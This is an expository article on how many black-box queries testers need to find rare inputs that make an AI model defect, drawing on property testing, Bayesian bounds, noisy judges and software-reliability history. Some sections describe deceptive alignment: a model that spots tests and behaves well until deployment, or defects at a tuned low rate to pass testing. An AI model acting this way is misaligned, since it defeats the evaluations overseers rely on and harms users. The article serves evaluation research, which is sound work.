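# Query Complexity of Finding Rare Defection Inputs by Black-Box Testing

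## The problem of telling a safe model from one that defects on rare inputs

Black-box testing of an AI model means giving the model inputs and examining its outputs, without access to its weights, internal activations or training. Developers rely on it heavily before they release a model, but test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of inputs, while deployed language models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A fault that affects one input in ten million will probably go undetected in every such test and then occur hundreds of times a day in use.

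In theoretical computer science, the query complexity of a problem is the number of inputs a tester must try to reach the right verdict with a stated probability. Here the tester is looking for defection, which is behaviour that the developer forbids and would recognise as forbidden on seeing it, but that the model produces only on some inputs.

Counting queries relies on the generous assumption that the tester can recognize a defection when one occurs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes the same assumption by including a detector for catastrophic actions, and the center's researchers admit that they do not know how to build a good one. The query count leaves out that difficulty and measures only how hard it is to reach a bad input.

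### Two models that differ on a few inputs

*Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the same centre, gives a toy example. Unknown to its developers, a model infers the current year from every input. It behaves exactly as they want unless it concludes that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something completely different. A tester who sees only outputs has to come up with an input that leads the model to that conclusion. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough, because an invented president or some other detail could look wrong, and a capable model might infer that it is being tested.

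In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) formalises this kind of situation as two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is a safe function f₀. Under the second, it is a function f₁ that agrees with f₀ on every input outside a trigger set S and defects on the inputs in S. In Hilton's example, S contains every input from which the model would conclude that 2032 has come. If all of a tester's queries fall outside S, both hypotheses predict the same answers, so no analysis of those answers can favour either. Srivastava first assumes that the two models' outputs never overlap on S, so one query in S is enough to tell them apart; a later result allows partial overlap. Because the tester has no copy of f₀ to compare against, defection has to be recognisable by itself.

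In a query, the tester gives the model one input and observes the output. Rarity, written ε, is the probability that an input from the test distribution falls in S. Deployment prevalence, written δ, is the probability that an input met in deployment falls in S. The two can differ greatly without anyone intending it. Srivastava describes a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. In the 2032 example, ε stays close to zero for any test set of genuine documents from earlier years, while δ stays close to zero for years and then jumps to nearly one.

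Let m be the number of test queries and n the number of deployment uses. A query that lands in S is a hit, and a test record with no hits is clean. A safe model always produces a clean record. A model that defects on some inputs produces one with probability η, called the miss probability.

A passive tester draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution. An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers and need not sample from the test distribution. For any search procedure, the search hit rate q is the probability that a given query is a hit. It equals ε for a passive tester who samples from the test distribution, and cleverer searches are designed to raise it.

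### Deciding, finding and estimating

A tester may want to decide whether a trigger set exists, find an input in it, or estimate how often the model will receive such an input. These tasks require different numbers of queries, though people often call all of them "detecting" hidden behaviour.

Finding a trigger proves that one exists, but knowing that one exists may not help a tester find it. Hwang and Seok (2026) give an example in *What Response Marginals Miss*, which studies backdoors in image classifiers, where an attacker has made some alteration of the image produce a label the attacker chose. They construct H possible models and H candidate triggers, with each model responding to exactly one candidate. The tester knows this from the start, so needs no queries to decide whether a trigger exists. If each query reveals only whether the candidate worked, finding the right one with certainty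 takes H − 1 queries in the worst case. With 24 candidates, that is 23 queries, and the last candidate is identified by elimination. Hwang and Seok count any trigger that works often enough as a success, whether or not it is the one the attacker planted. A safety tester should do the same, since any member of S exposes the model.

Estimating the probability of a rare output can be feasible even when finding an input that produces it is not. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. No feasible search would find an input with a prescribed hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output.

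An estimate of how often a model defects can be reasonable even if it leaves open whether the model ever defects. The Alignment Research Center describes a function on N inputs that is equally likely to be zero everywhere or to equal one at a single input, where telling the two cases apart is computationally hard. A sensible estimate of the frequency of ones is 1/(2N), although the true value is either 0 or 1/N. This estimate relies on knowing how the function was chosen, which a tester who sees only outputs does not know.

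The simplest method for such a tester is to draw inputs and count how many trigger defection. Wu and Hilton note that when the probability of defection is well below one over the number of draws, the count is almost always zero, so the tester cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. More elaborate estimators that search for triggering inputs can fail when the search finds none. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one such method often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returned an estimate of zero.

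### Property testing and its distance promise

Deciding has the longest theory behind it, under the name of property testing. Goldreich (2017), in *Introduction to Property Testing*, defines the task as distinguishing objects that have a given property from objects that are far from having it. The object is usually a function f on a large domain of N points. The tester has query access: it picks a point x, learns f(x) and pays for one query. A property is a set Π of functions, for instance all those that take the value 1 on more than half of their points. The distance between two functions is the fraction of points on which they differ, and the distance from f to the property is the distance to the nearest function that has it:

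dist(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)]

dist(f, Π) = the minimum of dist(f, g) over all g in Π

A tester with proximity parameter κ must accept with probability at least 2/3 when f has the property Π, and reject with probability at least 2/3 when dist(f, Π) exceeds κ. Either answer is acceptable for functions that lack the property but are within κ of it, on the assumption that such cases do not arise or do not matter.

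That promise reduces the number of queries needed. Goldreich (2016), *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, illustrates this with the majority property just mentioned. With the promise, a tester can average the values at on the order of 1/κ² sampled points, regardless of N, whereas every method without it needs a number of queries proportional to N. The proof takes a random function with exactly half its values equal to 1 (rounded down if N is odd) and makes a second function by changing one randomly chosen 0 to a 1. Only the second function has the majority property. Until a query lands on the changed point, the tester gets the same answers from both functions, so after m queries its probabilities of accepting them differ by at most m/N, even if the tester is adaptive.

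The altered point in that proof is a trigger set with one member. Property testing needs few queries because the tester is allowed to miss differences on so few inputs.

To make the correspondence exact, let Π be the set of models that never defect, and measure distance under the test distribution instead of weighting all inputs equally, a variation that Goldreich (2016) allows in *Ramifications and related topics*. The smallest change that makes a defecting model safe alters its outputs only on the trigger set, so the model's distance from Π is the probability of that set, ε. A property tester with κ = 0.01 may accept a model that defects on one test input in ten thousand without violating the definition. To be sure of catching that model, the tester must set κ below ε, and the number of queries then grows at least as fast as 1/ε. Srivastava therefore classes the search for rare triggers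 as a sparse property testing problem.

Goldreich's lecture notes list circumstances in which it is reasonable to ignore small distances. Objects close to the property may be nearly as useful as objects that have it, or experience may show that objects are either perfect or very bad. Neither circumstance applies to hidden defection. A nearly safe model is of little use if one defection would be a disaster. Distance also depends on the distribution used to measure it, so a model at distance 10⁻⁹ under the test distribution can be at distance close to one under the deployment distribution. Goldreich's later notes describe the extreme case, in which the relevant distribution is arbitrary and the tester gets no samples from it. The tester then has to query every point, because the distribution might concentrate on any of them.

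The same distinction applies to estimation. Goldreich separates estimating distance to within a fixed amount from estimating it to within a fixed ratio. With a tolerance of 0.001, an estimate of zero is correct for the safe model and for every model whose rarity is 0.001 or less. To meet a ratio guarantee, the estimator would have to distinguish zero from values extremely close to it, which is the same problem as deciding whether a model is safe. Goldreich avoids this by requiring the ratio guarantee only above some minimum distance.

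### Rare inputs and rare samples

So far we have assumed that each input always gives the same output, but language models usually sample their answers, so the same input can produce a refusal nine thousand times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a fixed input x produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, written p(x) here. A failure that happens once in a million uses may therefore come from a rare input that causes it reliably, or from an ordinary input that causes it only rarely.

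Harmful answers that appear only in rare samples are common in practice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with safety training, without using jailbreaks (prompts built to get around that training). For each request, they compared the answer produced by always taking the most likely next token with 10,000 sampled answers. An automatic judge scored each answer for harmfulness.

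| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single output | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 tries per request, even a low rate of false alarms by the judge could cause many requests to be flagged wrongly. But the same judge flagged fewer than a fifth of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 74 per cent flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

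One formula covers both kinds of failure. A sampled answer is a fixed function of the input x and a random seed r, the string of random bits that the sampling procedure consumes. Hilton makes the same move in answer to a question from the audience, treating a random model as a deterministic one with random bits added to the input distribution. The trigger set then consists of pairs (x, r), and rarity is the average elicitation probability:

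ε = Pr[(x, r) ∈ S] = E[p(x)]

Suppose p(x), the probability that the model defects on input x, is either 1 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest, or one in a million on every input. The rarity is 10⁻⁶ in both cases, and a passive tester who takes one answer from each fresh input has the same chance of seeing a defection.

The two cases differ when the tester can choose inputs. In the first, where defection depends on x, repeating an input wastes a query, and choosing inputs skillfully may help. In the second, where defection depends on r, a repeated input is as good as a new one and skillful choice doesn't help, because the tester controls x but not r.

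Measures of risk can also detect one kind and miss the other. Jones and colleagues define behaviour frequency as the share of inputs whose elicitation probability p(x) exceeds some threshold, and aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure when each of n inputs gets one answer, 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)). The model that fails one time in a million on every input has a behaviour frequency of zero at a threshold of one half, but its aggregate risk over ten million uses is above 99.99 per cent.

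### Why deceptive alignment raises the question

The two hypotheses apply however the trigger set arose, whether from a gap in the test data, as with the snow, or from an attacker. Wu and Hilton describe deceptive alignment as a particularly challenging case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well in training and testing so that it can act otherwise later. Such a model tends to lower ε while leaving δ high, because the trigger set excludes any input it recognises as a test. A model might not need to recognise tests at all. The Alignment Research Center observes that a model usually spends longer in deployment than in training, so it could defect at random with a constant probability too low to show up in training but high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually.

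The centre's researchers still think testing might work. Even a model skilled at deception should sometimes mistake a test for deployment, while a benign model will almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The deceptive model would therefore be slightly more likely to act catastrophically during testing. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for this difference on an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet in deployment. For the 2032 model, Hilton would randomise the president's name and other details in the articles, hoping that some combination looks convincing.

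The centre concedes that this hope has a limit. For a deceptive model, one particular future input may be a good occasion to defect, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve. Testers who cannot produce that input may be unable to tell whether the model will defect on it.

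## How the cost of random testing grows with rarity

The simplest search needs no guess about where the triggers lie: a passive tester makes m queries with inputs from the test distribution and looks for a defection. Suppose for now that the tester recognises every defection and never mistakes a harmless answer for one. Each query misses the trigger set with probability 1 − ε, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so the miss probability is

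η = (1 − ε)ᵐ

The same expression gives the mean of N, the number of queries up to and including the first hit. N is greater than k exactly when the first k queries all miss, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The mean of N is the sum of these probabilities over k = 0, 1, 2, …, a geometric series that adds up to 1/ε. A trigger set with a rarity of one in a thousand therefore takes a thousand queries to hit on average. A tester who stops after 1/ε queries still has about a 37 per cent chance of having missed the trigger set.

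To bring the miss probability down to a chosen η, the tester solves for m:

m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/η) / ε

The approximation works because −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit and about 4,600 for a 99 per cent chance.

| Rarity ε | Queries for 95% detection | Queries for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
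| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The number of queries needed grows much faster with the rarity of the triggers than with the confidence required. If the triggers become ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many queries. Squaring the miss probability, say from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, only doubles the number.

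Srivastava states both results as Theorem 6.1 of *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*: the first hit takes 1/ε queries on average, and detection with probability at least 1 − η requires ln(1/η)/ε queries, rounded up. For ε = 0.001, the second formula gives 2,996 and 4,606, slightly more than the exact figures in the table. The difference comes from the proof, which uses the inequality 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε) to get (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−mε), then picks m so that the right-hand side equals η. This proves that ln(1/η)/ε queries are enough, but not that fewer would fail, and in fact very slightly fewer are enough.

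Since −ln(1 − ε) is at most ε/(1 − ε), a passive tester needs at least (1 − ε)ln(1/η)/ε queries. This lower bound differs from the upper bound by ln(1/η), which is about three queries at 95 per cent confidence and fewer than five at 99 per cent, however rare the triggers are, so the theorem is right as stated for practical purposes.

Public test suites are too small to find very rare failures reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a failure that occurs once in a hundred prompts. If the failure occurs once in a thousand prompts, AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has a 59 per cent chance of missing it, and the largest suite has a 12 per cent chance. If it occurs once in ten thousand, the largest suite has an 81 per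 cent chance of missing it.

These figures make the suites look better than they are, because their prompts are not independent draws. Developers often write many prompts from one template, and a model's answers to them tend to pass or fail together. Kaur suggests a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts.

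### The rule of three

A tester with a clean record can turn the calculation round and ask how large ε might still be. Setting the miss probability to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − ε)ᵐ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ ln(20)/m ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 520 clean tests the upper bound is one in 174, and after 2,100 it is one in 701.

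The 95 per cent figure describes the method, in that fewer than one series of tests in twenty would find no defections if the true rarity were above the bound. The tester also needs a prior probability to calculate the probability that this particular model is safe.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, turns the bound into an acceptance rule. The evaluator fixes the highest tolerable failure rate before testing. This prevents an evaluator from running whatever tests the budget allows and then declaring the resulting bound good enough. A safety claim is treated as supported only if the upper bound is at or below the threshold, and otherwise remains unresolved. With no failures, 29 trials are enough for a threshold of 0.10, while a threshold of 0.001 requires 2,995 trials.

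A model in heavy use can defect many times even when testing has put a low upper bound on its defection rate. If deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, which is often untrue, m tests without a defection are compatible with up to about 3n/m defections in n uses. After 3,000 such tests, that is up to about 1,000 defections per million uses.

### Why a better analysis of the same data cannot help

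So far the tester has only looked for hits. A subtler analysis of the answers would not help without a hit, because answers with no hits look the same whichever of the two models produced them. Le Cam's two-point method uses this to set a lower bound on any passive tester's error rate. The method measures how differently two hypotheses distribute the data. If the data look nearly the same under both, any analysis must often give the wrong answer under at least one.

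The measure is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the record of one query, meaning its input and output, under the safe model and the defecting model. Take any event A concerning that record. Inputs outside the trigger set S contribute equally to P₀(A) and P₁(A), because the two models behave identically there. Only inputs in S can make a difference, and their total probability is ε. So P₀(A) and P₁(A) differ by at most ε whatever A is, and

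TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε

Suppose we run both models on the same m random inputs with the same random seeds. Their records differ only if at least one input lands in S, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. The probability of any event differs between the two models by at most the probability that the records differ, so the total variation distance between the distributions of the complete records is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava proves the same bound with this technique, called coupling.

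Now let A be the event that the tester, by any method at all, declares the model unsafe. The probability of A under the safe model is the chance of wrongly condemning it. Under the defecting model, it is one minus the chance of wrongly clearing it. Because these two probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ,

P(condemning a safe model) + P(clearing a defecting model) ≥ (1 − ε)ᵐ

A tester who condemns a model after a hit and clears it otherwise never condemns a safe model, and clears a defecting one with probability exactly (1 − ε)ᵐ. The total error of this rule equals the bound, so no other rule has a smaller total error. A tester can still lower one error by raising the other, for instance by randomly condemning some models that produced no hits, but the random choice uses no information about the model.

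The proof holds no matter how much the tester knows. Even a tester with a full description of both models, including every member of S, could do no better if the inputs arrived at random. A tester can reduce the number of queries only by choosing the inputs, and one who knew S could query a member of it directly.

Srivastava also extends the argument to triggers that do not always expose the model. If the two models' outputs on trigger inputs differ by at most c in total variation distance, one query separates the hypotheses by at most cε. With c = 0.1, a passive tester needs about ten times as many queries as with c = 1.

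### What a clean record does to belief

A tester who starts with a prior probability that the model defects can update it by Bayes' theorem. A safe model always gives a clean record and a defecting one gives it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so after m clean tests

posterior = prior × (1 − ε)ᵐ / (prior × (1 − ε)ᵐ + 1 − prior)

Given a 10 per cent prior probability that the model has triggers and 3,000 clean tests, the posterior probability depends almost entirely on how rare any triggers would be.

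| Rarity ε of the suspected triggers | Chance that a defecting model gives a clean record | Posterior probability that the model defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.0% | 0.55% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 74.1% | 7.6% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 97.0% | 9.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.7% | 9.97% |

In practice the tester does not know ε. Suppose the 10 per cent prior is spread evenly over the four rarities in the table. The same 3,000 clean tests then lower the probability of defection only to 7.1 per cent. They nearly rule out a model that defects once in a thousand inputs, and the two rarest kinds make up more than 70 per cent of the remaining probability of defection. Clean tests therefore change the relative likelihood of each rarity more than they reduce the overall probability of defection.

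The number of tests needed also depends on the tester's prior beliefs. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) analyzes an event that has probability 0 under one hypothesis and ε under the other. A tester who thinks defection is unlikely, and wants to reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to a tenth of the prior probability of defection, needs on the order of 1/ε tests, however small that prior is. If the tester is instead nearly certain that the model defects, and wants the chance of a wrong verdict to be at most a tenth of the small prior probability of safety, the number of tests increases by a factor that grows with the logarithm of one over that probability.

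How low the posterior must go before release depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Kaur defines L as the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, and recommends deployment only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If a safe model never defects, each clean query multiplies those odds by 1 − ε, so the tester needs about ln(L × prior odds)/ε clean queries. With even prior odds, this comes to 4.6/ε when L is 100 and 13.8/ε when L is a million, so a ten-thousandfold increase in L only triples the number of queries.

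Kaur's numbers are about twice as high, at 9,204 clean prompts for L = 100 and a harm rate of one in a thousand. They are higher because Kaur compares the unsafe model with one that does harm half as often, so a clean record favours the better model less strongly. Since both models sometimes fail, a single failure also no longer proves that the tested model is the unsafe one, as it would if the safe model never defected. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of one in a hundred, a clean record in Kaur's comparison is evidence 1.4 times as strong as one observed failure.

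### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read millions of answers, so testers usually use another language model as a judge, and the judge makes errors. Let α be its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a harmless answer, and suppose at first that it flags every real defection. The judge then flags a safe model's answers at a rate of α and a defecting model's answers at a rate of almost α + ε. If α is larger than ε and the tester cannot check individual flags, the only evidence of defection is a small rise in the number of flags.

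Over m queries, a safe model triggers about αm flags, with a standard deviation of about √(αm). A defecting model adds about εm more. This excess is detectable only when εm is several times √(αm), so the number of queries needed is proportional to α/ε².

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe responses (α = 0.01) and a defecting model defects on one query in 10,000 (ε = 10⁻⁴). A million queries to a safe model then produce about 10,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 100. A defecting model adds only about 100 more, which is too few to distinguish it reliably from a safe one. Limiting the chance of calling a safe model defecting, and of calling a defecting model safe, to 5 per cent each takes about 11 million queries, compared with 30,000 with a perfect judge.

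A different statistical test would not improve this scaling. Pensia and colleagues explain that, when two hypotheses start out equally likely, the number of samples needed to tell them apart is proportional, up to constant factors, to one over their Hellinger divergence. This divergence is 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) for two distributions p and q, summed over the possible outcomes. The divergence between flag rates of 0 and ε is about ε/2, which gives the 1/ε rule again. The divergence between rates of α and α + ε is about ε²/(8α) when ε is much smaller than α, which gives α/ε².

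The calculation also assumes that the tester knows α exactly. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.01 per cent and the tester believes it is 1 per cent, a perfectly safe model looks just like one that defects once in ten thousand inputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction for a judge's errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Writing s for the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real defection, the correction is

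estimated ε = (flag rate − α) / (s − α)

An error in α carries over directly into the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation: if 0.1 per cent of items break the rules and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, about half of its flags are false. To measure a small α to within ε, a tester needs on the order of α/ε² items that people have verified as harmless, so calibrating the judge can take as much work as the test itself.

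If a reviewer checks every flag and can tell real defections from false ones, the tester again needs only 3/ε queries, plus roughly 3α/ε checks. In the example with α = 1 per cent and ε = 10⁻⁴, a tester makes 30,000 queries and gets about 300 false flags, plus about three real ones if the model defects. Most of the effort then goes into reviewing harmless answers, about a hundred for each real defection.

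Judges also miss defections, and checking flags doesn't find the missed ones. With sensitivity s, a query produces a true flag with probability sε, so the number of queries rises to ln(1/η)/(sε) and the rule-of-three bound loosens to 3/(sm). *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that one judge had a sensitivity of about 0.2, which would make both numbers five times larger. If nobody has measured s, a record without flags puts no limit on the failure rate, because a judge that never flags anything would produce the same record. *Catching One in Five* reaches the same conclusion and calls for independent human data.

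### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers faced the same calculation decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A conventional program responds to each input in a fixed way, but its inputs arrive more or less at random. So a fault that only some inputs activate causes failures at a certain rate, just as a trigger set does.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to confirm the usual safety targets, which were failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average with a single copy of the software, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running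 at once. A proper statistical test needs several failures, and Butler and Finelli put its expected length at 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Rushby (2009) estimates in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that random testing can feasibly measure failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ if test inputs occur with the same probabilities as in real operation. British assessors used 10⁻⁴ as a target for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), confirming that a system meets this target takes between 10⁴ and 10⁵ test demands, which agrees with the 30,000 to 46,000 from the one-over-rarity rule.

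Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of failure-free operation should lead someone to believe. They put a prior distribution on the unknown failure rate and updated it after t₀ hours without a failure. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

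t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. Someone with no other evidence must therefore observe 10⁹ failure-free hours to have even odds of another 10⁹. Almost the same formula holds for queries. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the next million uses are all free of failures is about 0.3 per cent.

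This sounds much worse than the 0.55 per cent chance of defection in the table above because the priors differ. The table starts from a 90 per cent belief that the model never defects, while a flat prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. That 90 per cent belief cannot come from testing. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a system that is supposed to have a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but has run for only 10³ hours. In one of their examples, the observer gives the system a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting 10⁶ hours before the test and a 50 per cent chance afterwards.

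Strong priors therefore need another kind of evidence. Rushby uses Littlewood's idea of assigning a probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, can raise that probability. The probability that the program fails on a random demand is at most the probability that it is imperfect.

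Repairing faults as they appear does not reduce the amount of testing needed as much as some engineers hoped, because programmers must find a bug before they can repair it, and a bug that affects a fraction p of inputs takes 1/p random inputs to find on average. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the failures seen while programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate to the program after the last repair. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

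Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in real test data. As engineers debugged a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rare. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests that found no failures no longer fully apply to the repaired system. Developers who retrain an AI model on each failure they find face the same two problems.

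People also hoped that redundancy would reduce the amount of testing needed. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote, the system fails only when at least two go wrong on the same input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. Under that assumption, testers could confirm each version's failure rate and calculate the system's rate from those.

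Experiments contradict the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Rushby therefore calls it naive to multiply the failure rates of separate versions.

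If failures aren't independent, testers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, and that rate is as small as the one they set out to avoid measuring. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who assumed independence would then estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. For two AI models that check each other, the inputs that matter are those that trigger both. Random testing takes 1/p queries on average to find one, where p is the probability that a random input triggers both models.

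Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held, and noted that some requirements had become stricter while the ability to confirm them had not kept up. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because in their view the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had already moved the limit by making very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether testers could trust the software that runs and judges those tests.

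The same shift occurs with language models, which testers can query in parallel. Angell and colleagues collected over three million answers from each of their models, about a hundred times as many as Rushby's 10⁻⁴ would require. But a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would raise about 30,000 false alarms on that many answers, and someone would have to check them.

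## Testing on inputs that match deployment

The number of queries a passive tester needs depends on the rarity ε, but the harm to users depends on the deployment prevalence δ. Testers therefore try to make their inputs resemble those the model will receive in deployment.

Suppose no input is more than C times as likely in deployment as in testing. Adding up the probabilities of all inputs in the trigger set S gives

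δ = Σ P_dep(x) ≤ C × Σ P_test(x) = Cε

So ε is at least δ/C, and by the one-over-rarity rule about

m = C ln(1/η) / δ

queries are enough to keep the miss probability at or below η. After m clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on δ is about 3C/m. If the two distributions are identical, C is 1 and the tester pays nothing extra.

The tester doesn't need to know anything about the triggers, because the condition covers every input. The test set can also contain many irrelevant inputs. If a tenth of the test inputs are random draws from deployment and the rest come from anywhere, every input is at least a tenth as likely in testing as in deployment, so C is at most 10. If snow falls on one test trip in a thousand but on nearly every trip the car's owner makes, C is about 1,000.

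A bound on the ratio is more useful here than ordinary statistical closeness. Srivastava considers a tester whose stand-in for the deployment distribution is within total variation distance τ of it. For the frequency of defection, this guarantees only that δ ≤ ε + τ. A stand-in with τ = 0.01, though excellent for most purposes, could omit every trigger even when triggers make up 1 per cent of deployment.

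Testers can guarantee a limit on how much more common any kind of input is in deployment than in testing by mixing real deployment inputs into the tests. They can't establish that limit by comparing a sample of inputs from each, because a kind of input that appears in neither sample could still be a thousand times more common in deployment.

### Too few tests, even with perfect matching

Perfect matching leaves a problem of scale. Take a model with ε = δ = 10⁻⁸, a million tests and a billion deployment uses. The expected number of defections in deployment is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10, while the chance of seeing at least one in testing is

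1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁶) ≈ 1%

The tests are perfectly representative of deployment, but there are a thousand uses for every test. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a defection would take about 300 million tests.

The model that defects at a constant low rate, which the Alignment Research Center described, exploits this gap without having to tell a test from real use. If it defects with probability ε on every input, the chance that it passes m tests and then defects at least once in n uses is

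(1 − ε)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

A model with a high defection rate ε is caught in testing, and one with a very low rate probably never defects in deployment. With m tests and n deployment uses, the probability that a model passes every test and then defects at least once is largest when ε is about ln(1 + n/m)/n. This maximum probability depends only on the ratio n/m.

| Deployment uses per test | Highest chance of passing every test and then defecting |
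|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With a million tests and a billion uses, a model has the best chance of passing every test and then defecting at least once in deployment if it defects on about seven inputs in a billion. That chance is more than 94 per cent for any rate between 3 and 50 in a billion. An accidental fault could have a rate in that range too, but only by luck.

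Developers who monitor deployment may catch defections that testing missed. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, the first defection comes after 100 million uses on average, a tenth of the way through the billion uses, and they could then withdraw the model. This plan is acceptable only if they can tolerate the harm from that first defection.

### Triggers that are more common in deployment

If triggers are more common in deployment than in testing, a tester can also badly misjudge how much harm the model will do. Theorem 4.1 of Srivastava puts a lower limit on this error. The tester has to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss per use on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the loss gap, the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and on all other inputs. For any method of estimating the risk from m passive queries, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or defecting,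 is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

δL is the smallest possible difference between the two models' risks, and (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that a defecting model produces a clean record. The factor of 1/4 is the product of two halves. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is off by at least half their difference, and a tester who starts with even odds picks the wrong side half the time when the record carries no information.

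Suppose it snows on one test trip in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) and on 90 per cent of the owner's trips (δ = 0.9). The car always fails in snow and never otherwise, so L = 1. After 1,000 test trips, the error is at least 0.20 for one of the two models; after 30,000, this lower bound falls to 0.011. How quickly the bound falls depends only on ε, while δ determines how large the error can be. A tester who finds a trigger learns only that the model defects, and needs separate information about deployment to work out how often.

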